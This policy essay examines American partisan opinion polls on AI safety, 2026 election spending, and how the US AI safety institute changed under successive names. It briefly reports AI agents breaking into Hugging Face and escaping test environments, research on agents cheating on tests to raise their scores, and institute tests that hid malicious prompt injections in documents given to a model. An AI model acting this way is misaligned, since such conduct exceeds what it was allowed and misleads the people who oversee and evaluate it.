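| A large set of duties that begins at one size | No. Companies just below the line hold back |

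The French estimate of 5.7% shouldn't be applied to AI. It comes from labour law, whose cost depends on how many people a company employs, not on how dangerous its products are. Its useful lesson is about how to design thresholds. If training a slightly larger model would immediately subject a start-up to a long list of duties, the start-up has a reason not to train it. If the duties increased gradually, with a simple report first and outside tests only for much larger models, no single step would be worth avoiding.

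The app study applies better to companies that build products on AI models than to those that build the models. Makers of AI travel planners and homework helpers are much like app developers, since there are many of them, their costs are low and nobody knows which product will succeed. The study therefore strengthens the case for exempting small developers, provided that the exemption doesn't end in a sudden jump in obligations, as it does in France.

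Medical devices have the most in common with frontier models, but time matters more in AI. The extra wait Stern measured used up 16% to 21% of the period in which a pioneering device had the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business. If competitors overtake a new AI model within six months, a seven-month wait would use up its entire lead, and a two-week wait would use up about 8% of it. A licensing system as slow as the FDA's would therefore be far more damaging in AI than in medicine, while a short test might be less of a burden than the delay device makers already accept.

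The finding that lighter rules did no harm is also risky to apply to AI. Contact lenses had been on sale for years before the FDA relaxed its requirements, whereas each new frontier model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Frontier models look more like the untried heart devices, for which strict testing seemed worthwhile. But clinical trials show fairly reliably whether a heart device works, and tests of AI agents are not yet as reliable, so the same delay for testing is harder to justify.

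Liability has less effect on companies that couldn't pay for the damage, and in AI that could include even the richest companies. A faulty ventilator tube injures one patient at a time, and a large manufacturer can compensate everyone who is injured. If an AI system disabled a country's power grid, the damage could exceed the value of the company that built the system.

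## How far the public and the parties are divided

People who call AI safety a partisan issue may mean that Republican and Democratic politicians use the term differently, that the two parties' supporters disagree about the dangers of AI, or that the term itself changes people's opinions. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, Vance could mock "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris while most of his voters wanted more safety rules.

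Speeches, votes, laws and campaign money can show how politicians differ. To find out whether each party's supporters disagree, a pollster has to ask both groups the same question and report the answers separately. Testing whether the word "safety" affects the answers takes an experiment, because everyone in an ordinary poll hears the same wording. The pollster asks a random half of the sample about "AI safety rules" and the other half about "AI security rules", and keeps everything else the same.

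### What voters choose

Newspapers widely quoted two Quinnipiac University polls in the autumn of 2026. In the first, a national poll of registered voters released on 29 September, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, described the choice in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) as one between a candidate who wants guardrails and would "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go". A voter who wants both guardrails and full speed has no good answer to that question, so the 71% is not an exact measure of support for stricter rules.

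The second poll came out a day later. Choi Won-jin of the Korean news site Newspim reported that Quinnipiac had interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, and that 81% of them put safety ahead of innovation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of these respondents said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% said they should not. It also reports that 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

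The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Of those polled, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought staying ahead was more important.

These totals are compatible with a large disagreement between the parties. If 95% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans wanted safety first, the total could still be close to 80%. Other polls break down the answers by party, and the differences are much smaller than those 35 points.

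In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said it should. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) covers a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters that a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran jointly. In that poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should give priority to protecting the public rather than promoting innovation.

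The most plainly worded question is in *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. The summary doesn't name the pollster. When asked which they prioritised most in AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that in a Vanderbilt University poll in March, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support regulating AI, by 61% to 56%.

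The partisan gap is the difference between the shares of the two parties' supporters who hold a view. In the September poll, 77% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of the way Donald Trump was doing his job. That gap of 73 points is about ten times the gap on safety among the same people. This is a better comparison than one with climate change, the usual example of an issue with a large gap, because that would require separate polls with different wording and sampling.

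| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if slower | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Vanderbilt, in Axios, March 2026 | Regulate AI | 56% | 61% | 5, Republicans higher |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Prioritise safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
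| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Approve of Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 40% | 36, Republicans higher |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Approve of Trump's work as president | 4% | 77% | 73, Republicans higher |

The small gaps could be partly due to chance. If the September poll reached about 350 supporters of each party, chance could easily produce a six-point difference. But Gallup, Fox and the September poll all found Democrats slightly keener on safety, so a modest difference probably exists. Age mattered more than party in the Fox poll, where 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

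Most of these poll questions mentioned a cost, which makes safety harder to favour. Researchers at the University of Maryland went further and presented respondents with the argument that regulation would harm innovation. Respondents found it persuasive, yet majorities of both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

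For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Even a temporary ban beat no regulation, by 63% to 17%. But few politicians openly argue for no regulation at all. Their usual alternative is a light set of national rules in place of state laws, and voters might be more closely divided if offered that choice.

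Voters may also care less about the most powerful models than these majorities suggest. In *Proceed with Caution*, a survey by the centrist think tank Third Way, 84% supported safety standards for such models, but only 58% did so strongly. Strong support was higher for protecting victims of scams and deepfakes (74%) and for safety standards on chatbots that children use (70%). The pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half of voters' worries, and competition with China came last.

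### Where their supporters differ

The parties' supporters disagree more about the speed of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Most supporters of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Republicans placed more importance than Democrats on growing the economy and competing with countries such as China, and less on limiting environmental harm.

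Data centres divide the parties slightly more. In the Quinnipiac figures that WSHU reported, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans would oppose a data centre in their own community. That 30-point gap is large, but a majority of each party is opposed. Malloy said people were worried about noise, energy use and the environment, which have little to do with whether a model might help somebody build a weapon.

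Republicans also like AI more than Democrats do. In another Fox News poll before the midterm elections, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. This seems fairly new. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which surveyed Americans daily, found that Republican support for developing AI appeared to overtake Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidency.

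The timing suggests that enthusiasm for AI depends partly on who is in power. Democrats may have liked AI less once they associated it with Trump and the executives around him. But other things happened in those months, and neither survey can separate their effects from the election's.

Opinion on what chatbots should be allowed to say may split more along party lines. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) asked Americans and Germans about four forms of AI moderation, among them making systems safe and reducing bias. Supporters of the Democrats in America and the Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour all four. The researchers think people were taking cues from their leaders, because the pattern matched what the parties' politicians were saying. But people may instead choose a party whose views they already share.

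This fits the Republican objection to "safety" fairly well. Republican voters want the government to keep AI under control, but they are less sympathetic to "safety" when it means correcting what a chatbot says about race or sex. A pollster who asks about "AI safety" without defining it can't tell which meaning respondents have in mind.

### Does the word change the answer?

No pollster appears to have published an experiment that gives the public the same question with and without the word "safety". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) comes closest. It describes a survey in which AI researchers received one of two definitions of "AI safety research" before saying how much society should prioritise it. The definition made no detectable difference among the 1,329 who answered, and 70% overall wanted more priority for such research. But both versions contained the phrase "AI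 safety research", so the survey tested the effect of the definition, not the label. The respondents were also specialists, who probably already had their own idea of the subject.

The Fox poll of May 2026 and the anonymous poll of September are roughly comparable because both asked people to choose between innovation and an alternative. Fox called the alternative protecting the public interest, and the September poll called it safety. If "safety" had become a Democratic word, Republicans should have been noticeably less willing to choose it than "protecting the public interest."

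Republicans were no less likely to choose "safety" than "protecting the public". Fox reported almost no undecided voters in May, so the fair comparison leaves out September respondents who were unsure. Of the Republicans who made a choice in September, 80% chose safety (73 out of 91), compared with the 77% who chose protecting the public in May. Among Democrats, the figures were 89% and 83%. The comparison is crude because the samples were different and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two polls, which may have made everyone more cautious. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the word "safety" repels large numbers of Republican voters.

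"Regulation" may be a less popular word than "safety". In the Rutgers survey of August 2026, 59% wanted AI "strictly regulated" because of its risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards. But strict regulation is a stronger demand than a standard, so the difference doesn't establish that the word itself is less popular. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that didn't ask about strictness, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents all said the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*).

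The British government's new word, "security", might appeal to Americans, judging by another question in the second Quinnipiac poll. More of them were worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). "Security" fits the first fear but fits the second badly, and 73% of the same sample were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

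A proper experiment would need a large sample. If a pollster split the 350 or so Republicans in an ordinary poll between the two wordings, each group would have only about 175 people, and chance could easily produce a nine-point difference. Reliably detecting a real effect of five points would take about 1,200 Republicans for each wording, or a national sample of around 7,000. The experiment would be worth paying for because politicians on both sides already act as if they knew the result.

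The polls do show that Lutnick did not have to drop "safety" to satisfy ordinary Republicans. In the year he renamed the American institute, 79% of Republicans told Gallup they wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security. Any protection the new name gave the institute was from politicians and officials.

### What the politicians do

In the autumn of 2026, Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, although he had just persuaded technology executives to sign voluntary safety commitments. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, emphasized the dangers after winning re-election in November. He accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning that their own products might cause human extinction.

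Republican and Democratic officials differed over AI before this quarrel began. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before or around the time the two national institutes opened. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of government regulation of AI in general, and of rules to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". The question put all three words together, so some Republicans may have objected only to "fair".

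The parties are less neatly divided in their votes and laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate rejected the ban. Republicans held the majority there, so at least some of them must have opposed it. That September Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced a bill for a temporary ban.

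Democratic leaders were slow to take up the issue. When Republicans were trying again to block state AI laws in December 2025, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, avoided taking a position and said the question hadn't reached the leadership yet. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) contrasted his response with a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes the ban on state laws. In that poll, 56% of Democrats wanted their leaders to fight the ban. Only 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to give safety enough priority.

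The best-known state laws come from California, Colorado and New York, where Democrats are strong, so they are poor evidence of what Republicans will accept. Florida provides better evidence. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship there in 2026, endorsed state AI rules after a political group that opposes such rules had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both called for federal action on AI.

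Some politicians also pursue the aims of AI safety without using the word "safety". Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, has proposed a law on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, the kind of test that governments founded the safety institutes to run. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, promised "transparency, accountability, and technical standards" after her victory, and the last of these would also suit Lutnick's renamed centre.

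### The money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. One of its founders is Brad Carson, who had been calm about the institutes' new names.

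Both networks run one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. The money therefore reflects a split within the industry rather than a neat split between the parties, which we would expect if safety had become a Democratic cause.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent count of $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a higher combined total, with at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own account, more than $63 million for Public First. That total is still far below the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections.

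| Network | Candidates for Congress who won | Largest contests |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | Helped to defeat Alex Bores in New York; lost with Darline Graham in South Carolina |
| Public First | 10 of 17 | Lost with Bores; won with the authors of state AI laws in California and Colorado |

Leading the Future has the better record, but it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where wins don't show whether voters want light regulation. Some of the winners may not vote as the group wants. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, promised "federal guardrails" and said AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids".

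The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in June for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who had helped write New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The money may have hurt Bores, but the result doesn't show that Democratic voters rejected AI safety.

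In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state. On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A few days before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the super PACs had begun to change tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

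Opposition to AI probably did not decide these contests. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats to win Congress. But the Democrats were already 12 points ahead in Quinnipiac's poll of 29 September, and also led on health care and the cost of living. Most Republicans in close races lost whichever network had backed them, according to Fortune's tally, which Stan cites. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done clearly better than the others.

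The ballot measures are clearer evidence because people voted only on data centres. But the votes show how people feel about having one nearby, and a person who dislikes the noise and the electricity bill may have no view on whether the government should test AI models before release.

### Britain

The parties' positions in Britain don't match the American ones. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute and a Labour government took "safety" out of its name, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the word were inherently left-wing.

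The public's preference for safety also extends beyond America. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that showed people invented packages of AI rules whose features, including their aim, varied at random, to measure how much each feature mattered. In every country people preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation, and the preference was about equally strong in each of the three areas of AI use described to them.

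### Divided leaders, or undecided voters?

On one reading, American leaders have quarrelled over safety while their voters agree. The small gaps between the parties' voters support this reading, as does the fact that the gaps were no larger in September 2026 than in 2025, after more than a year of hostile speeches. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. Donalds's support for state rules fits Jacquez's prediction.

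The other reading is that voters have yet to take sides because few of them know what the sides are. The September poll supports this. Almost every Republican in it had an opinion on Trump's work as president, but 42% were unsure about his handling of AI. Only 42% of Republicans thought he prioritized innovation, while 28% thought he prioritized safety and 30% didn't know. Many Republicans who want safety first may therefore believe that Trump agrees with them, or may never have considered whether he does.

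Voters are also unsure which party to trust on AI. In the poll it released on 29 September, Quinnipiac asked voters which party would handle each of seven issues better. On AI, 29% saw no difference between the parties or gave no opinion, compared with 10% on the economy and 9% on immigration. The Democrats led on AI by 42% to 29%, but few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage, and voters in Fox's poll were almost evenly split.

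The second reading explains more. It accounts for the agreement on safety in general, the uncertainty about Trump, and the wider gaps on speed and data centres, where the parties' differences are easier to see. It applies mainly to Republicans, because 86% of Democrats already disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and only 10% were unsure. If he keeps calling the warnings a hoax, Republican voters will have to notice that he disagrees with them. Some will change their minds about AI and others about him. A pollster could find out which by repeating the September questions in a year.

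Until then, broad agreement among voters doesn't make a law likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and the president can veto whatever passes. A Republican senator who opposes AI rules can therefore block them even if three-quarters of his voters want safety first, as long as other issues matter more to them when they vote.

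## The US institute under three names

The Commerce Department created the US institute in November 2023 to carry out tasks from President Biden's executive order of the previous month, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so a later administration could change its duties, name and director without new legislation, and Trump's has changed all three.

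### Three lists of duties

The institute set out its plans in May 2024. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support the organisations and researchers working on it. The staff would test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks", write guidelines on testing and on reducing risks, and do technical research. They would work with companies, civil society groups and similar institutes abroad.

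A year later the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership but leave its duties, including work with other countries, largely unchanged. Axios thought NIST's funding would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the name. The institute had narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, and the White House was proposing to shrink NIST's budget.

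Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave it six duties, three of which continue the founding plans fairly closely: writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models, and coordinating with other federal agencies.

The choice of risks did change. The 2024 plan covered "potential and emerging" risks, but the centre now had to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This matters most for loss of control, because it is much harder to demonstrate that some future model will resist being switched off than that a current one writes working attack code. By the time anyone can demonstrate it, people may already depend on the model. But "such as" leaves the list open, and OpenAI's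 agents demonstrated a loss-of-control risk when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The centre could therefore study agents that escape from test environments without any change to its duties.

The other three duties were mostly new. The centre was to compare American systems with those of adversaries and track how widely people adopt foreign systems. It was to look for "malign foreign influence" and backdoors (concealed ways to enter or control a system) in adversaries' AI. It was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The 2024 plan had also included foreign work, but the aim of that work was to agree on safety science with allies.

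The science of AI safety was dropped as a goal, along with emerging risks and the promise to work with civil society. It is less clear that bias or misinformation was dropped from the institute's duties, because the department's 2024 summary doesn't list them either.

The third list is nearly a copy of the second. On the centre's current page, NIST has changed "AI" to "SI" throughout, so the centre now evaluates "SI capabilities". The only other notable change is that the text now refers to "NIST staff" where it used to name NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner. The new name seems to date from autumn 2026. NIST was still using the old one when it updated a report on 12 August. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), is dated 2017 because NIST created it that year, but the agency had retitled it by 30 September 2026.

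### What the testers did

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The figure may include tests from before the renaming, so it doesn't show whether the pace of testing rose or fell afterwards.

The same announcement covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute had signed its first model-access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. Companies often give the testers a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, because testers may not see what a model can do if it refuses to answer. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Later in the month of the announcement, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing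 the new agreements without giving a reason, Transformer reported, but this didn't cancel them.

In March, NIST (2026) presented slides describing the terms of its agreements with AI companies. Testers can examine models before and after release, and the companies waive their terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards. The centre shares its results with each company confidentially. It also chairs a group called TRAINS, which lets the small office draw on experts from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

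The slides also list five focus areas, beginning with the spread of AI through the American economy. None of the five mentions harm to the public, and together they leave out most of the centre's work. A later slide on the centre's tests lists chemical and biological dangers, hacking, and attacks on AI agents.

Some of this work concerns faults that can occur without an attacker. The staff published research on how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores, and it is still on the centre's page under the third name. The cleaning robot of 2016 that disabled its own vision had the same fault. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave a related example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

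The centre's published assessments have mostly covered Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the centre's methods. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Staff downloaded it, ran it on their own servers, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup.

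To test GLM-5.2's security, the institute's staff gave it a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. None of 31 publicly known attacks took control of the model. Attackers can also invent new ones, so the staff used a program that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

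They then tested whether the model would help an attacker. It refused most openly malicious requests. When they gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose, it never refused.

A buyer could also use the report to check Z.ai's advertising, which placed GLM-5.2 roughly between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test that the centre wrote, they scored 42% and 61%. The private comparison is probably more useful, because companies can't easily train a model for a test they have never seen.

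The centre and the British institute together tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers directed the model to attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through.

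The two institutes published this a few days before the deadline Moonshot had set for letting anyone download the model. NIST records that they had also jointly tested an unreleased model under their old names, so they kept cooperating after "safety" was removed from both names.

### The consortium keeps a group on bias

In May 2026 NIST also renamed the AI Safety Consortium, the group of companies, universities and other organisations that it had set up alongside the institute, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Six task groups now do its work, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. They cover testing, the science of measurement, documentation, chemical and biological security, "risks and impacts", and the bias and limitations of generative tools.

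The group on bias is a surprise, because in 2025 NIST removed "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and the AI Action Plan told the agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk management framework. The group's title is broad enough that it may work on political bias in chatbots, which the administration does object to, and may also study whether a hiring program gives women lower scores.

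FedScoop found that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, although the consortium had grown to about 280 members. This makes it nearly impossible to compare the group with what came before. New members need relevant technical skills, and NIST will take them on a "first-come, first-served basis". The group on bias could therefore consist mainly of companies that sell generative tools or mainly of their critics, depending on who applies first.

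### Three leaders between April and July

In April 2026, ten months after "safety" was dropped from the centre's name, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it. The White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

Burns's successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term (Mitchell 2026). Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary (Axios 2026), but Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted both men. The evidence that it ousted Burns is much stronger than the evidence that it ousted Fall.

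Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took over as acting head of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none by 8 November, according to the Associated Press, which also reported staff departures without giving a number. Transformer had written in July that the centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. His title was head of AI safety, although the centre had dropped "safety" from its name a year earlier.

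### Did the centre stop publishing?

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave other agencies a large part in testing. According to Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

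A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally, according to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report. Transformer and the Associated Press later reported that publication had stopped.

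The centre's own page nevertheless lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. The assessment was published after the order to pause took effect. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says the staff completed the work on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, with an update in August.

Most likely the pause never covered every report, or officials soon allowed exceptions. Both assessments concern Chinese models, and the administration has an interest in publicising their weaknesses. In a letter on 30 June, Budd, a Republican, had asked for publication to resume and praised the centre's work on Chinese systems in particular. The GLM-5.2 report came out 17 days later, though that doesn't prove the letter had any effect.

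Khanna's letter of 13 August fits this explanation. He asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports, yet he quoted the Kimi K3 assessment in the same letter. He also complained, more narrowly, that the centre no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's propaganda. The centre had published such findings for DeepSeek, and Trump's own AI Action Plan had called for such tests, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject.

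In November, the Associated Press said the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad if it means everything since June. Under its third name, the centre has published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The statement may be accurate for model assessments since August. NIST's news list shows none after Kimi K3, but the list is incomplete because it also omits GLM-5.2.

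The public could read little about American models even before the pause. The only two reports on named models in the March slides are about DeepSeek, and the centre's agreements keep results for the companies confidential. But the report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, includes American models for comparison, and such reports may be the only place to find the American government's view of those models' hacking skills. On one test of building software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

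### The seven points at each name

| Point | AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | CAISI, 2025–26 | Third name, since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | "Potential and emerging" risks, with no fixed list | "Demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons; foreign systems | The same list |
| Tests run | Tests of advanced models, including one with Britain | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, perhaps including earlier ones | No new assessments in public |
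| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Still voluntary |
| Publication | A joint test with Britain, plus guidelines | Reports on Chinese models; a partial halt from June 2026 | Guidance on incidents |
| Staff and money | A growing team, with a new base near San Francisco | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan; two directors gone in four months | $10 million a year; an acting director |
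| Independence | Part of NIST | The White House removed a director and restricted reports | A reported informal line to the White House |
| Influence on decisions | No power over releases | Little effect on the main decisions of 2026 | Unclear |

The institute's remit changed when it took its second name, but its tests continued. The largest losses, which affected publication, leadership and independence, came later, while it still had that name. Its official duties have so far hardly changed under the third name.

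### Name, money, law or politics?

When Fall resigned, Stanciuc (2026) called the 2025 renaming "more than cosmetic" in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. That is true of the remit, which changed in the same announcement, but the name is a poor explanation for what went wrong in 2026. Burns would still have been a former Anthropic employee if the agency had been called the AI Safety Institute. Officials restricted the reports amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which would have worried them whatever the agency was called.

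Ten months may be too short to rule out slower damage from the new name, through hiring and budgets. But the setbacks of 2026 came from specific decisions by a few people in the White House, and there is no sign that the staff had gradually lost interest in safety. The loss of the propaganda findings is especially hard to blame on the missing word, because Lutnick had made looking for foreign influence an official duty when he removed "safety", and the results still didn't stay public.

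The British institute is a rough comparison, since it dropped "safety" from its name four months before the American one did. According to Transformer, it has more than three times the American centre's staff and appears to have more influence within its own government. This suggests that an institute doesn't need the word to do well.

Money explains part of the difference. The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

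A better-funded centre could test more models and probably find more faults. Transformer reports that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American centre may have found some and reported them confidentially. But more money would not have kept Burns in his job or allowed his successors to publish.

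People who say the centre lacks legal authority may mean either of two things. One is that it can't make companies give it models or act on its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI are also promoting private evaluators, whose access they can limit, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role that would leave for government testing. That's a fair question, but the centre had no power over companies under its first name either. The British institute has none today and still seems to have more influence.

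The centre also has no legal protection from its own government. This is the bigger problem, because White House politics explains most of what happened in 2026. The clearest example is the imposition of export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The centre seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But the test results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which Transformer describes as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

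The June order can be read in a similar way. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, the Journal reported, according to Gizmodo. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks power stations could help an attacker choose one. Budd accepted that the country needed the NSA's expertise. He argued that the centre should work alongside the agency and publish what it safely could, because researchers and companies outside government build on the centre's findings.

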